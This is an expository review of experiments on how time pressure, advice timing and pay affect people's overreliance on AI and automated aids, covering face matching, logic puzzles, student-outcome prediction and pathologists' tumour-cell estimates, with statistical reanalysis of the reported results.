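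Yet people with the aid had lower sensitivity than the aid alone, however much time they had. They would have matched it by following every recommendation, so they must have overruled some correct advice and lost more by doing so than they gained by correcting the aid's errors. More trust in the aid would have improved their results, even though the shorter search looks like over-trust.

### Following the aid about half the time

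*Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* (2022) compared people's performance in a simulated baggage search with the predictions of several models. The least efficient model came closest, in which a person defers to the aid's diagnosis with a probability of 50%. In the formula for correct decisions, *w* is then 0.5, so aided accuracy is only halfway from the person's own to the aid's.

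An experiment on face matching fits the same description. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, the participants said whether both belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

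The table compares people's final answers with the halfway point. The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Halfway between first answer and system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |

The system helped hurried people most, raising their accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for people with 10 seconds. People also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of trials) than after 10 (14.8%), which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance. But they point out that hurried people's first answers were less accurate, and so differed from the system's more often. If people deferred in about half of these disagreements at every viewing time, this alone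 would account for much of the increase, so hurried people may have had more occasions to defer without being much readier to do so.

The halfway pattern also suggests how an aid can seem to protect people from the effects of a deadline. Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered the accuracy of first answers by 4.8 percentage points, but of final answers by only 2.2. In a small experiment, researchers could miss an effect that the aid had roughly halved and conclude that the shorter deadline did not harm people with an aid.

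People deferred to the system more often when they were less sure of their own answer. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the trials on which their first answer was a guess, but on only 6.7% of those on which they had called it definite. This is reasonable in principle, but their confidence was a poor guide. Definite first answers were right 73.9% of the time, while the system was right on 93.5% of the same trials, so even people who felt certain would have done better, on average, to follow it.

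Over the whole experiment, people changed 1,513 wrong answers to match the system when it was right, and 138 right answers to match it when it was wrong. An overreliance rate would include only the second group. Seeing the system's wrong answers reduced people's accuracy on those trials by 31% at 10 seconds and 44% at 2 seconds. Having less time may therefore have led people to accept more of the system's errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

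An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to people's high accuracy without help. Tunstall and Rice similarly found that haste helped less when targets were easy.

The face-matching experiment is better evidence of how people weigh advice than of whether they check it. The faces disappeared before the system's answer was shown, so people could not look again and could only compare the answer with what they remembered. A physician reviewing a drafted reply sees the machine's answer first and can still open the patient's record, but a deadline may lead the physician to skip checking it.

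## Logic puzzles under a timer

Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles that stay on the screen beside the AI's answer, unlike the faces in the matching experiment. Anyone who takes the time can work out whether the AI is right. The researchers tested four groups: people with and without AI, each with and without a timer.

### Prescribing medicines to aliens

Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing its medicine. In one puzzle, brain fog meant low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also worked but treated fewer symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one such as vitamins scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

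The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a reason that people could easily verify, an intermediate symptom such as low blood pressure. Half of the puzzles were hard. They looked like the easy ones, but people had to work through many of the other medicines to be sure which was best.

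There were four conditions:

- no AI
- advice first, with the recommendation shown alongside the puzzle
- advice second, with the recommendation shown after an initial answer that people could then change
- mixed, with one of the other three chosen at random for each puzzle

The 60-second timer did not cut anyone off. People who got advice second had a suggested 20 seconds more to reconsider, and another clock showed how much of the shift was left. The experiment compared more time pressure with less, because people without a timer also had some reason to hurry. Everyone had to treat as many aliens as possible in a fixed shift, and the top performer in each condition won a $3 bonus.

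The overreliance rate in these experiments measures how often people follow either wrong or second-best advice. It therefore includes both people who confirm that vitamins work and move on and people who never look at the rules.

### Haste that outlasted the timer

In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the timer. When the advice came first, the overreliance rate was 0.51 without the timer and 0.56 with it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.13). When the advice came second, the rate was 0.37 without the timer and 0.42 with it.

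The researchers noticed that people whose first shift was untimed behaved differently in their next untimed shift. These people had worked a timed shift in between, and they kept up much the same pace after the timer was removed.

Such a carry-over can hide most of a real effect. Suppose the timer raises overreliance from 0.41 to 0.59, and people who have worked with it stay at 0.59 even in later untimed shifts. People who start with the timer then have no untimed shifts at 0.41, and people who start without it have one. Only a quarter of all untimed shifts are at 0.41, so the untimed average is (0.41 + 3 × 0.59) ÷ 4 = 0.545. The experiment would show a rise of 0.045 when the true effect is 0.18. The observed rise was 0.05, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the close match may be luck.

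Practice could also explain why people sped up, since they had solved puzzles for ten minutes before their second untimed shift. But it less easily explains why people's overreliance in the first shift predicted their overreliance in the other three when the first was timed (p = 0.006), but not when it was untimed (p = 0.64). The timer may have changed how people worked, though the groups compared had only 59 and 41 people.

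The students in the drone experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues also kept a habit they had formed while rushed. If reviewers at work do the same, a hospital that gives rushed physicians more time per message may see little improvement at first and wrongly conclude that lack of time was never the problem. But the alien experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so it cannot show whether such a habit would last overnight or through a quiet month.

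### Separate groups with and without the timer

To avoid the carry-over, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with the timer throughout or without it.

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
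| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Advice second | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

When the AI's advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The AI was equally accurate in both groups, and participants were randomly assigned to the timer, so the groups should have started with similar attitudes to AI. This is good evidence that time pressure can make people accept more bad advice.

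The timer seems to have had this effect by making people less willing to spend time on each puzzle, not by making checks impossible. Hurried people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds on average, well under the suggested 60. In the checking inequality, being less willing to spend time means a higher *c*, which stands for what a person gives up by checking.

When advice came second, overreliance rose less under the timer, and the increase was only marginal. In the mixed condition, overreliance was slightly lower with the timer than without it. Without the timer, people in the mixed condition relied on advice-first recommendations more than people who always got advice first (p = 0.001). Earlier researchers had also found that people relied on advice more when they saw it less often, and called this a scarcity effect. The effect disappeared under the timer. Time pressure may therefore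 affect people less when they already rely heavily on the AI.

Some of the 18-point rise may also come from people who checked the AI's medicine but stopped looking for a better one. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used the same puzzles but measured separately how often people accepted second-best medicines and wrong ones. In their first experiment, the half of participants who overrelied less accepted second-best medicines 58% of the time, but wrong ones only 22% of the time. The researchers conclude that these people checked that the recommended medicine worked and then didn't look for a better one. Time pressure could therefore raise such people's overreliance rate even if they still check every recommendation.

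### How the AI and the timer affected accuracy

The scores for people without AI and people with advice first can be put into the two-by-two comparison. Without AI, the timer lowered the average score by 15 points out of 100, from 66 to 51. With advice first, it lowered the score by only 3, from 77 to 74. If the effects of the AI and the timer had added up, hurried people with advice first would have scored 62.

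The interaction is therefore 12 points in favour of the AI, whereas it went against the AI in the invented experiment earlier. The estimate is rough because the group without AI was only half as large as the others. The standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 26 points. Accuracy held up about as well when the advice came second as when it came first, but in the baggage-screening experiments the aid protected people from the deadline only when the advice came second.

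Overreliance rose while accuracy barely fell, partly because the AI was more useful under time pressure. It outscored unaided people by 4 points without a timer and by 19 points with one, so people had good reason to follow it more when hurried, as in the drone experiments. Always accepting its advice would have earned 70 points, and accepting it at random some of the time would have earned less, so people who scored 74 must have recognised some of the bad advice.

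Hurried people also treated many more aliens. At the average speeds in the table, a person given advice first would treat about 29 aliens in a shift with the timer and 16 without it. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 points earned and 8 lost with the timer, and 12 earned and 4 lost without it. A physician who sped up this much would answer more patients correctly but make twice as many errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do and what happens to patients who are left waiting.

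The 18-point rise in overreliance cannot be divided up in the same way, because people without AI had no advice to over-rely on. Yet they must sometimes have chosen the medicine the AI would have recommended. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their measure ignores such chance agreement. They expect it to matter little, because there are many possible answers and they only wanted to compare participants with each other. But people make more mistakes when rushed, so chance agreement should be more common with the timer than without it.

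A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each alien has one best medicine, one second-best and three wrong ones. Unhurried people without AI choose the best 55% of the time and the second-best 22%, which gives the observed score of 0.66. Hurried people choose the best 36% of the time and the second-best 30%, which gives 0.51. If both groups spread their wrong answers evenly, they would match an unseen AI's bad advice 15% and 21% of the time. Overreliance would appear to rise by 6 points even though nobody had seen the AI. The researchers could have calculated the real figure by generating recommendations for the unaided group and counting how often people's answers matched them.

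### People who overrely throughout

Some people consistently overrelied much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in the second experiment into two equal groups by overreliance rate, calling them overreliers and not-overreliers. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the timer. Not-overreliers scored higher than both the AI and people working alone. Overreliers scored higher than people working alone only with the timer, and mostly did no better than the AI.

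This comparison is partly circular, because overreliers are by definition people who gave many of the AI's bad answers. The researchers therefore classified people using the first half of the shift and scored them on the second half, and found much the same pattern.

The timer can't explain why some people overrely more than others with the same timer. Those who overrely more may trust the AI more, care less about the task or be worse at puzzles. Someone who would score 51 alone gains by following an AI that scores 70, so consistent overreliance isn't necessarily misplaced trust. In 2024, none of the personality traits that the researchers measured with questionnaires significantly predicted overreliance. Some traits did in the 2025 paper, but they mostly differed between its two experiments.

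The 2025 experiments, in which everyone had the timer, show more clearly what overreliers were doing. The first had 147 participants and the second 526. In the first, two easy puzzles with deliberately wrong advice were enough to classify people correctly 92% of the time, though the overreliance rate that defined the groups seems to have included those same puzzles. Later in that experiment, some people got only advice first. Among them, overreliers averaged 26 seconds per puzzle, less than half of the suggested minute, and not-overreliers averaged 46.

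Overreliers also reported less effort and less pressure, although the difference in pressure was not significant in the larger experiment. The lower pressure does not rule out that they followed the AI because they felt rushed, since it may be a result of not checking, as with the medical students' ratings of mental load. Following the AI is quick, and a person who is well ahead of the timer has little reason to feel rushed.

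Making overreliers answer before they saw the advice seems to have helped them with hard puzzles. In the mixed condition of the 2024 experiment, overreliers under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they saw it after giving an initial answer. They took longer when they answered first, but they were still being timed, so they could have avoided at least some of the errors they made when the advice came first. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of perhaps two dozen people, and on easy puzzles answering first only slowed them down.

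Overreliance may be consistent within a shift and still depend on what people are used to. In the first 2025 experiment, participants had ten minutes of mixed assistance before the researchers changed it. Not-overreliers then accepted wrong advice 22% of the time, whichever kind of assistance they moved to. In the second experiment, the change came after about six minutes. Not-overreliers who moved to assistance that mostly showed the advice first accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who stayed with the mixture. The researchers suggest that six minutes was too short for people to learn to verify the AI's answers. The mixture may also account for part of the difference, because it often made people answer before they saw the advice.

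### Less time before or after the advice

A deadline can affect a person's own attempt at a problem or their consideration of the AI's answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each separately. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks in which they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

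Swaroop and colleagues report that less time for the initial answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and the effect differed between the two tasks. Less time for the final answer usually made them rely on it less. Participants mostly stuck to their initial answers and were more likely to adopt the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it.

This is the opposite of what happened to people who saw the alien advice first, but haste could explain both results, since people in a hurry may keep whatever answer they already have. That answer is the AI's if they see the advice first, but their own if they see it second, and they then need time to be persuaded to change it. A short final period could protect them from wrong advice but also stop them from benefiting from good advice.

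The timer in the alien experiments limited both the time to solve the puzzle and the time to reconsider the answer. Less time to solve the puzzle may have made people less sure of their own answer, while less time to reconsider may have made them less likely to change it. If these effects partly cancelled out, that could explain why overreliance rose only from 0.36 to 0.44 when the advice came second.

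### More time with the AI's answer in view

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem as a form of anchoring, in which people start from an answer they have seen and don't adjust far enough away from it. If adjusting takes time, people with more time should reject more wrong answers.

In the researchers' first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. They practised on 15 students, for whom the AI was right about 85% of the time, as the researchers had told them. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of these 36, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so the facts tended to point against the prediction shown.

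People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, though the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. Nobody could move on before the time was up, so skipping a check saved effort but no time, whereas in the alien experiments people could treat more aliens by working faster. The improvement therefore more likely reflects what people could work out in the time than how willing they were to spend it.

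More time did not help people catch the AI's other errors. The AI was right about 21 of the 36 students, so it made seven mistakes besides the eight predictions that the researchers had reversed. On the other 28 predictions, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. They could detect an error when the facts clearly contradicted the AI, but 15 more seconds helped little when they had no more information than the AI.

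The second experiment, with 479 people, included an unaided group, which provided a measure the alien experiments lacked. People in this group had 25 seconds per student and never saw the AI's predictions, yet they gave the same answer as the AI 62.3% of the time. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, they made the same mistake about 70% of the time.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the unaided group was right much more often, which makes it easier to see whether the AI misled people.

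| Condition | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
| --- | --- |
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds, told that the AI's confidence was low | 43.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |

When people had 25 seconds with or without the AI's answer, seeing it lowered their accuracy by 24 points, so it misled about 39% of those who would otherwise have been right (24.3 ÷ 61.8). Since the time was the same, the difference probably came from over-trust: the researchers had again presented the AI as 85% accurate, when it was right only 60% of the time in the main task. Raising the time limit from 17.5 to 25 seconds improved accuracy by about one point.

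Telling people that the AI's confidence was low added another six. Everyone told this also had the longer time, so the experiment cannot show whether the information would have helped without the extra seconds. No group had only 10 seconds and no AI, so the experiment also cannot fully separate the effects of haste from those of the AI.

One group had more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high, but did not know why. This group agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% for the two groups whose time did not depend on the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the group came to distrust the AI, perhaps because the longer times drew attention to its worst predictions. If so, an experiment that varies only the deadline may also change how much people trust the AI.

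Extra time also did little for people who had AI from the start of a longer task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30.

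The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began alone, but barely helped those who had the chatbot from the start. According to Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, the logs showed that with more time, people who began alone added many more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had it from the start added very few. People with early access also went back to the documents less often once they began writing. The experiment measured essay quality rather than missed errors, but it shows that people who have the AI's answer from the start may not use extra time to check it.

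## Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had medical experts do a routine part of their job with and without AI, and with and without a countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, extends the analysis of the same data. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger on average with it. Both results are hard to interpret, mainly because no expert did the task a second time without AI.

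### Estimating tumour cells twice

Before a laboratory looks for mutations in a tumour sample, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If a sample has less than that and the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists judge by eye.

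The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology staff. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage for 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In the second round they saw the AI's estimate before giving their own, so the first-round estimates show what each expert thought without it.

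The AI was a real image-recognition model that the researchers had trained on one of the three collections that supplied the images. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. To check it, experts could display coloured dots on the cells it had identified.

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Ten seconds was the average time per image of the fastest participant in a pilot test. The image and the AI's advice blurred after about 7.5 seconds, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment. Experts could still answer late, but without a clear view of either.

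The table gives the average distance between the experts' estimates and the true percentage.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Estimates were significantly more accurate with AI. The countdown raised experts' error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they used AI, but neither its overall effect (p = 0.19) nor its interaction with AI use (p = 0.46) was significant. A separate one-tailed test of the unaided estimates gave p = 0.045, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Ten seconds may have put only mild pressure on experts who normally make these estimates quickly.

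### How often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement

The researchers counted a case of automation bias when the expert's first estimate, made without AI, was on the correct side of the 25% cut-off, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
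| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

In another 29 cases, experts moved from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right side, in agreement with the AI. So more of the moves across the cut-off towards the AI were harmful than helpful, even though estimates were closer to the truth on average.

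The countdown may have made a difference even though the counts were equal. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for its effect of about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% or lowered it to 3%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

The countdown may also have left fewer correct judgements to overturn. Suppose the AI was wrong in 70 cases in each condition, and experts alone had been right in 56 of them without the countdown and 49 with it. Nineteen reversals would then be 34% of the correct judgements without the countdown and 39% with it.

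The 7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the cases in which the AI was wrong can give a much higher rate. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, report that physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 140 consultations, which is 20.7% of the total but 56.9% of the 51 in which the AI was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* does not state how often the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off, so its 7% cannot be converted into an overreliance rate.

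The experts were judging images from public research collections, so the 7% is not a rate of harm to patients. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, quotes a report that wrongly says the figure "represents real patients receiving wrong answers".

### How far experts moved towards the AI

The researchers also measured how much the AI's estimate influenced the expert's. Let *I* be the expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final one. The standard measure is

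weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, so the expert moved halfway to the AI's estimate. An expert who kept the first estimate would score 0, and one who adopted the AI's would score 1. If the true figure is below 25%, this expert's move is also one of the reversals counted above.

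The weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. To avoid this, the researchers used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the expert instead moves away from the AI's estimate, to 10%, the weight of advice is −0.5 but the reliance score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25.

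Haste can therefore raise the reliance score of an expert who ignores the AI. Suppose the AI's estimate is 20 points above the expert's first estimate, and the expert's second estimate is equally likely to be 5 points above or below the first. The weight of advice averages zero, but the reliance score averages 0.21. If haste makes the expert less consistent, so that the second estimate is 10 points above or below the first, the weight of advice still averages zero, but the average reliance score rises to 0.38. The observed rise from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but some or all of it could come from less consistent estimates.

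The same problem affects the finding that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The score fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. Experienced pathologists may trust their own judgement more, or their estimates may vary less from one reading to the next.

The researchers recognise that the score ignores direction, and they also ran a regression without this flaw. It predicts the expert's final estimate from a weighted combination of their first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, which they interpret as stronger anchoring, the effect that Rastogi and colleagues studied with predictions of student performance. But the researchers did not test whether this rise was statistically significant. In the paper's other regressions on samples of about this size, the weights have standard errors of 0.03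 to 0.04. If the standard errors here were similar, the rise was 1.2 to 1.7 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the countdown made errors worse

The researchers conclude that the countdown made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They measured frequency as the number of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned, and severity as how far the expert's estimate was from the truth in those cases. The average error was 8.4 points larger with the countdown.

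This conclusion is based on 38 cases and only descriptive statistics. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 points without the countdown and 20.7 with it. A simple test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −4 to 21 points. This overstates the precision because some cases involved the same expert or image.

Rosbach and colleagues (2024) attribute the larger errors to greater reliance on the AI, but reliance rose too little to account for them. In the 38 reversals, the reliance score was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. When a pathologist's final estimate lies between their first estimate and the AI's, a rise of 0.07 moves the final estimate toward the AI's by 7% of the gap between the other two. Adding 8.4 points to the error this way would require a gap of 120 points, but the scale only runs from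 0 to 100.

Chance may explain more of the difference. The error in a reversal depends partly on how wrong the AI was about that image, and 19 cases could easily include an unusual number of the AI's worst mistakes.

A larger error is not necessarily more harmful, either. If a sample contains 20% tumour cells, estimates of 30% and 50% lead to the same unsuitable test. But if two pathologists each estimate 30% for different samples, and the true figures are 20% and 5%, the test on the second sample is much more likely to miss a mutation. An average error in percentage points does not distinguish these cases.

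### The missing second reading without AI

Because the AI round always came second, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading an image again. Pathologists often disagree with their own earlier estimates. In *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists each estimated the level of a marker of cell division in 20 brain tumours twice. One put 13 of the tumours in the same category both times, and the other only 8.

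The experts in the countdown experiment were off by about 14 percentage points on average when they worked alone. If their errors follow a normal curve, they would put an image with 35% tumour cells below the 25% cut-off about 28% of the time. If the errors are also independent from one reading to the next, 28% of the experts who got such an image right the first time would get it wrong the second time, even without AI. The true share is probably lower, because a person who misjudges an image once is likely to misjudge it in the same way again. Even so, ordinary variation between readings could explain many of the 38 reversals.

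*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images alone and again three months later with AI. They changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those cases, the AI's diagnosis was correct, so following it cannot have caused the error.

*Stuck on Suggestions* does not give a similar count for the pathologists. If they crossed to the wrong side of the cut-off nearly as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, most of the reversals would be ordinary variation.

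The regression has the same weakness. If the true figure is 30%, the expert who first estimated 20% when the AI estimated 40% might reach 30% on a second look without AI. The weight of advice would again be 0.5, though the expert never saw the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate helps predict the second reading because both are estimates of the same figure.

Let *s* be the typical size of the expert's error and *a* the typical size of the AI's. If the images vary widely and all the errors are independent, a regression on two unaided readings would give the unseen AI a weight of about

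*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *a*²)

When the expert and the AI are equally accurate, this weight is 0.50. The countdown increased the experts' unaided errors by about 13%, which would raise the weight to 0.56. That is close to the rise the researchers observed, and it involves no influence from the AI.

The same formula also gives the best weight for someone who does see the AI's estimate and combines it with their own. Experts whose own estimates become less accurate under a deadline should rely more on the AI, like the screeners in the baggage example. The higher weight could therefore reflect inconsistent readings, a sensible response to the deadline, or uncritical acceptance of the AI's estimate, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

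In an additional analysis, the weight on the AI was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers suggest that experts could not fully disregard poor advice, even when they probably recognised it as poor. But a second unaided reading would also tend to fall nearer to whichever estimate was more accurate, so the regression would show some of this pattern even if nobody had seen the AI.

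The experts probably did not ignore the AI altogether, because their average error fell by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it. Practice might explain some of this improvement, though after many years of experience they probably had little to gain from seeing 20 images again.

Cusacovich and colleagues' study had a control that the pathology experiment lacked. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In 120 of them, the AI assistant produced suggestions but the physician did not see them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 56.9% of the time if they saw it and 40.4% of the time if they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Most of the errors that looked like overreliance would therefore have occurred anyway. The cases were deliberately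 difficult, so physicians and the AI may have made the same mistakes unusually often.

### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

The companion paper examines confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes. Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which the expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was wrong. When the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of that estimate, its weight in the regression was 0.60. When it was more than 15 points away, its weight was 0.43. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close to their estimate, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

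Some extra confidence is reasonable when two sources agree, but less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information even though they weren't.

The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but the link between how far the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate and how far it was from the final one was weaker with the countdown. The slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried experts accepted the AI's advice whether or not it agreed with them.

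If experts gave the AI more weight in general, that would explain this without any change in confirmation bias. An expert who always gives the AI a weight of *w* ends up at 1 − *w* times the original distance from its advice, so a slope of 0.65 corresponds to a weight of 0.35, and a slope of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44. The researchers compared close and distant advice because they realised that a fixed weight could produce the link, but they did not repeat the comparison for timed and untimed images.

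### Other studies of clinicians and reading time

Few studies of clinicians vary both the AI and the time available. Yi and colleagues gave clinicians one minute per image to simulate clinical pressure, but half of the diagnoses took three seconds or less, with or without AI, so the limit can't have put much pressure on them. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, they still adopted its answer 79.2% of the time. They had good reason to defer to it, because the AI was right about 95% of the images and the clinicians alone were much less accurate.

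Other researchers measured reading time without limiting it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that readers detected fell from a median of 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less closely at those images, much as people in the prescribing experiment checked less when the machine flagged nothing. Because no readers had a time limit, the study cannot show whether haste would have made this worse.

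*The PERFORM Study* (2025) did vary the time, but tested doctors and AI separately. Residents answered 73.2% of questions about obstetric and gynaecological cases correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. The language models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The models' lead therefore grew from about 4 points to 18, so hurried residents would have had a much stronger reason to follow the AI if they had seen its answers.

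A countdown on each image is also unusual for a pathologist. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that time pressure in practice usually comes from the number of samples waiting, so a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult one and make up the time elsewhere. Under the countdown, time saved on an easy image could not be used on a harder one.

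## Answers from language models: deadlines, pay and wrong advice

An experimenter can also keep the time for a task the same and pay people more for being right. If people then accept fewer of the AI's mistakes, at least some of them could have rejected more before but had too little reason to try. Several recent experiments have done this, mostly with answers from language models. The extra pay often reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but people who got wrong answers still did much worse than people working alone.

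### What a bonus can reveal

A bonus for right answers or a penalty for wrong ones raises *L*, the reviewer's loss from a missed error, in the checking inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. The table shows how large the penalty for a missed error must be to make a check worthwhile for each of four hypothetical reviewers, assuming that 10% of drafts contain an error and a check finds 80% of errors.

| Reviewer | Believed share of drafts with an error | Value of the time a check takes | Penalty needed |
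| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well informed, with time to spare | 10% | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Trusts the AI too much | 2% | $0.20 | $12.50 |
| Well informed, with a long queue | 10% | $1.00 | $12.50 |
| Deadline too short for any check | 10% | – | No penalty is enough |

If the penalty rises from $1 to $5, only the reviewer with time to spare starts checking. Feedback would work better than a higher penalty for the reviewer who trusts the AI too much. Once that reviewer learns the true error rate, a penalty of $2.50 is enough to prompt checking. Feedback would not help the two reviewers who are short of time, because they already know how often the AI is wrong.

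A $15 penalty would make all reviewers check except those who can't. If a large bonus leads reviewers to catch more errors, that doesn't show that they had enough time, because a reviewer with a long queue takes the time for the extra checks from other drafts. An experimenter who measures only the paid task won't see the effect on those drafts. If a bonus doesn't lead reviewers to catch more errors, the deadline may be too short, the bonus may be too small, or reviewers may be unable to recognise an error when they look for one.

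Pay can also make people try harder at the task, whatever they think of the AI. An experiment on pay therefore needs a control condition without the AI, as an experiment on deadlines does.

In the maze experiment that varied pay, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The higher reward reduced overreliance, with an estimated effect of 0.93 on the statistical model's scale. Highlighting the AI's proposed path on the maze, which made its mistakes easier to see, had a larger estimated effect of 2.47.

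### A chatbot with hidden instructions

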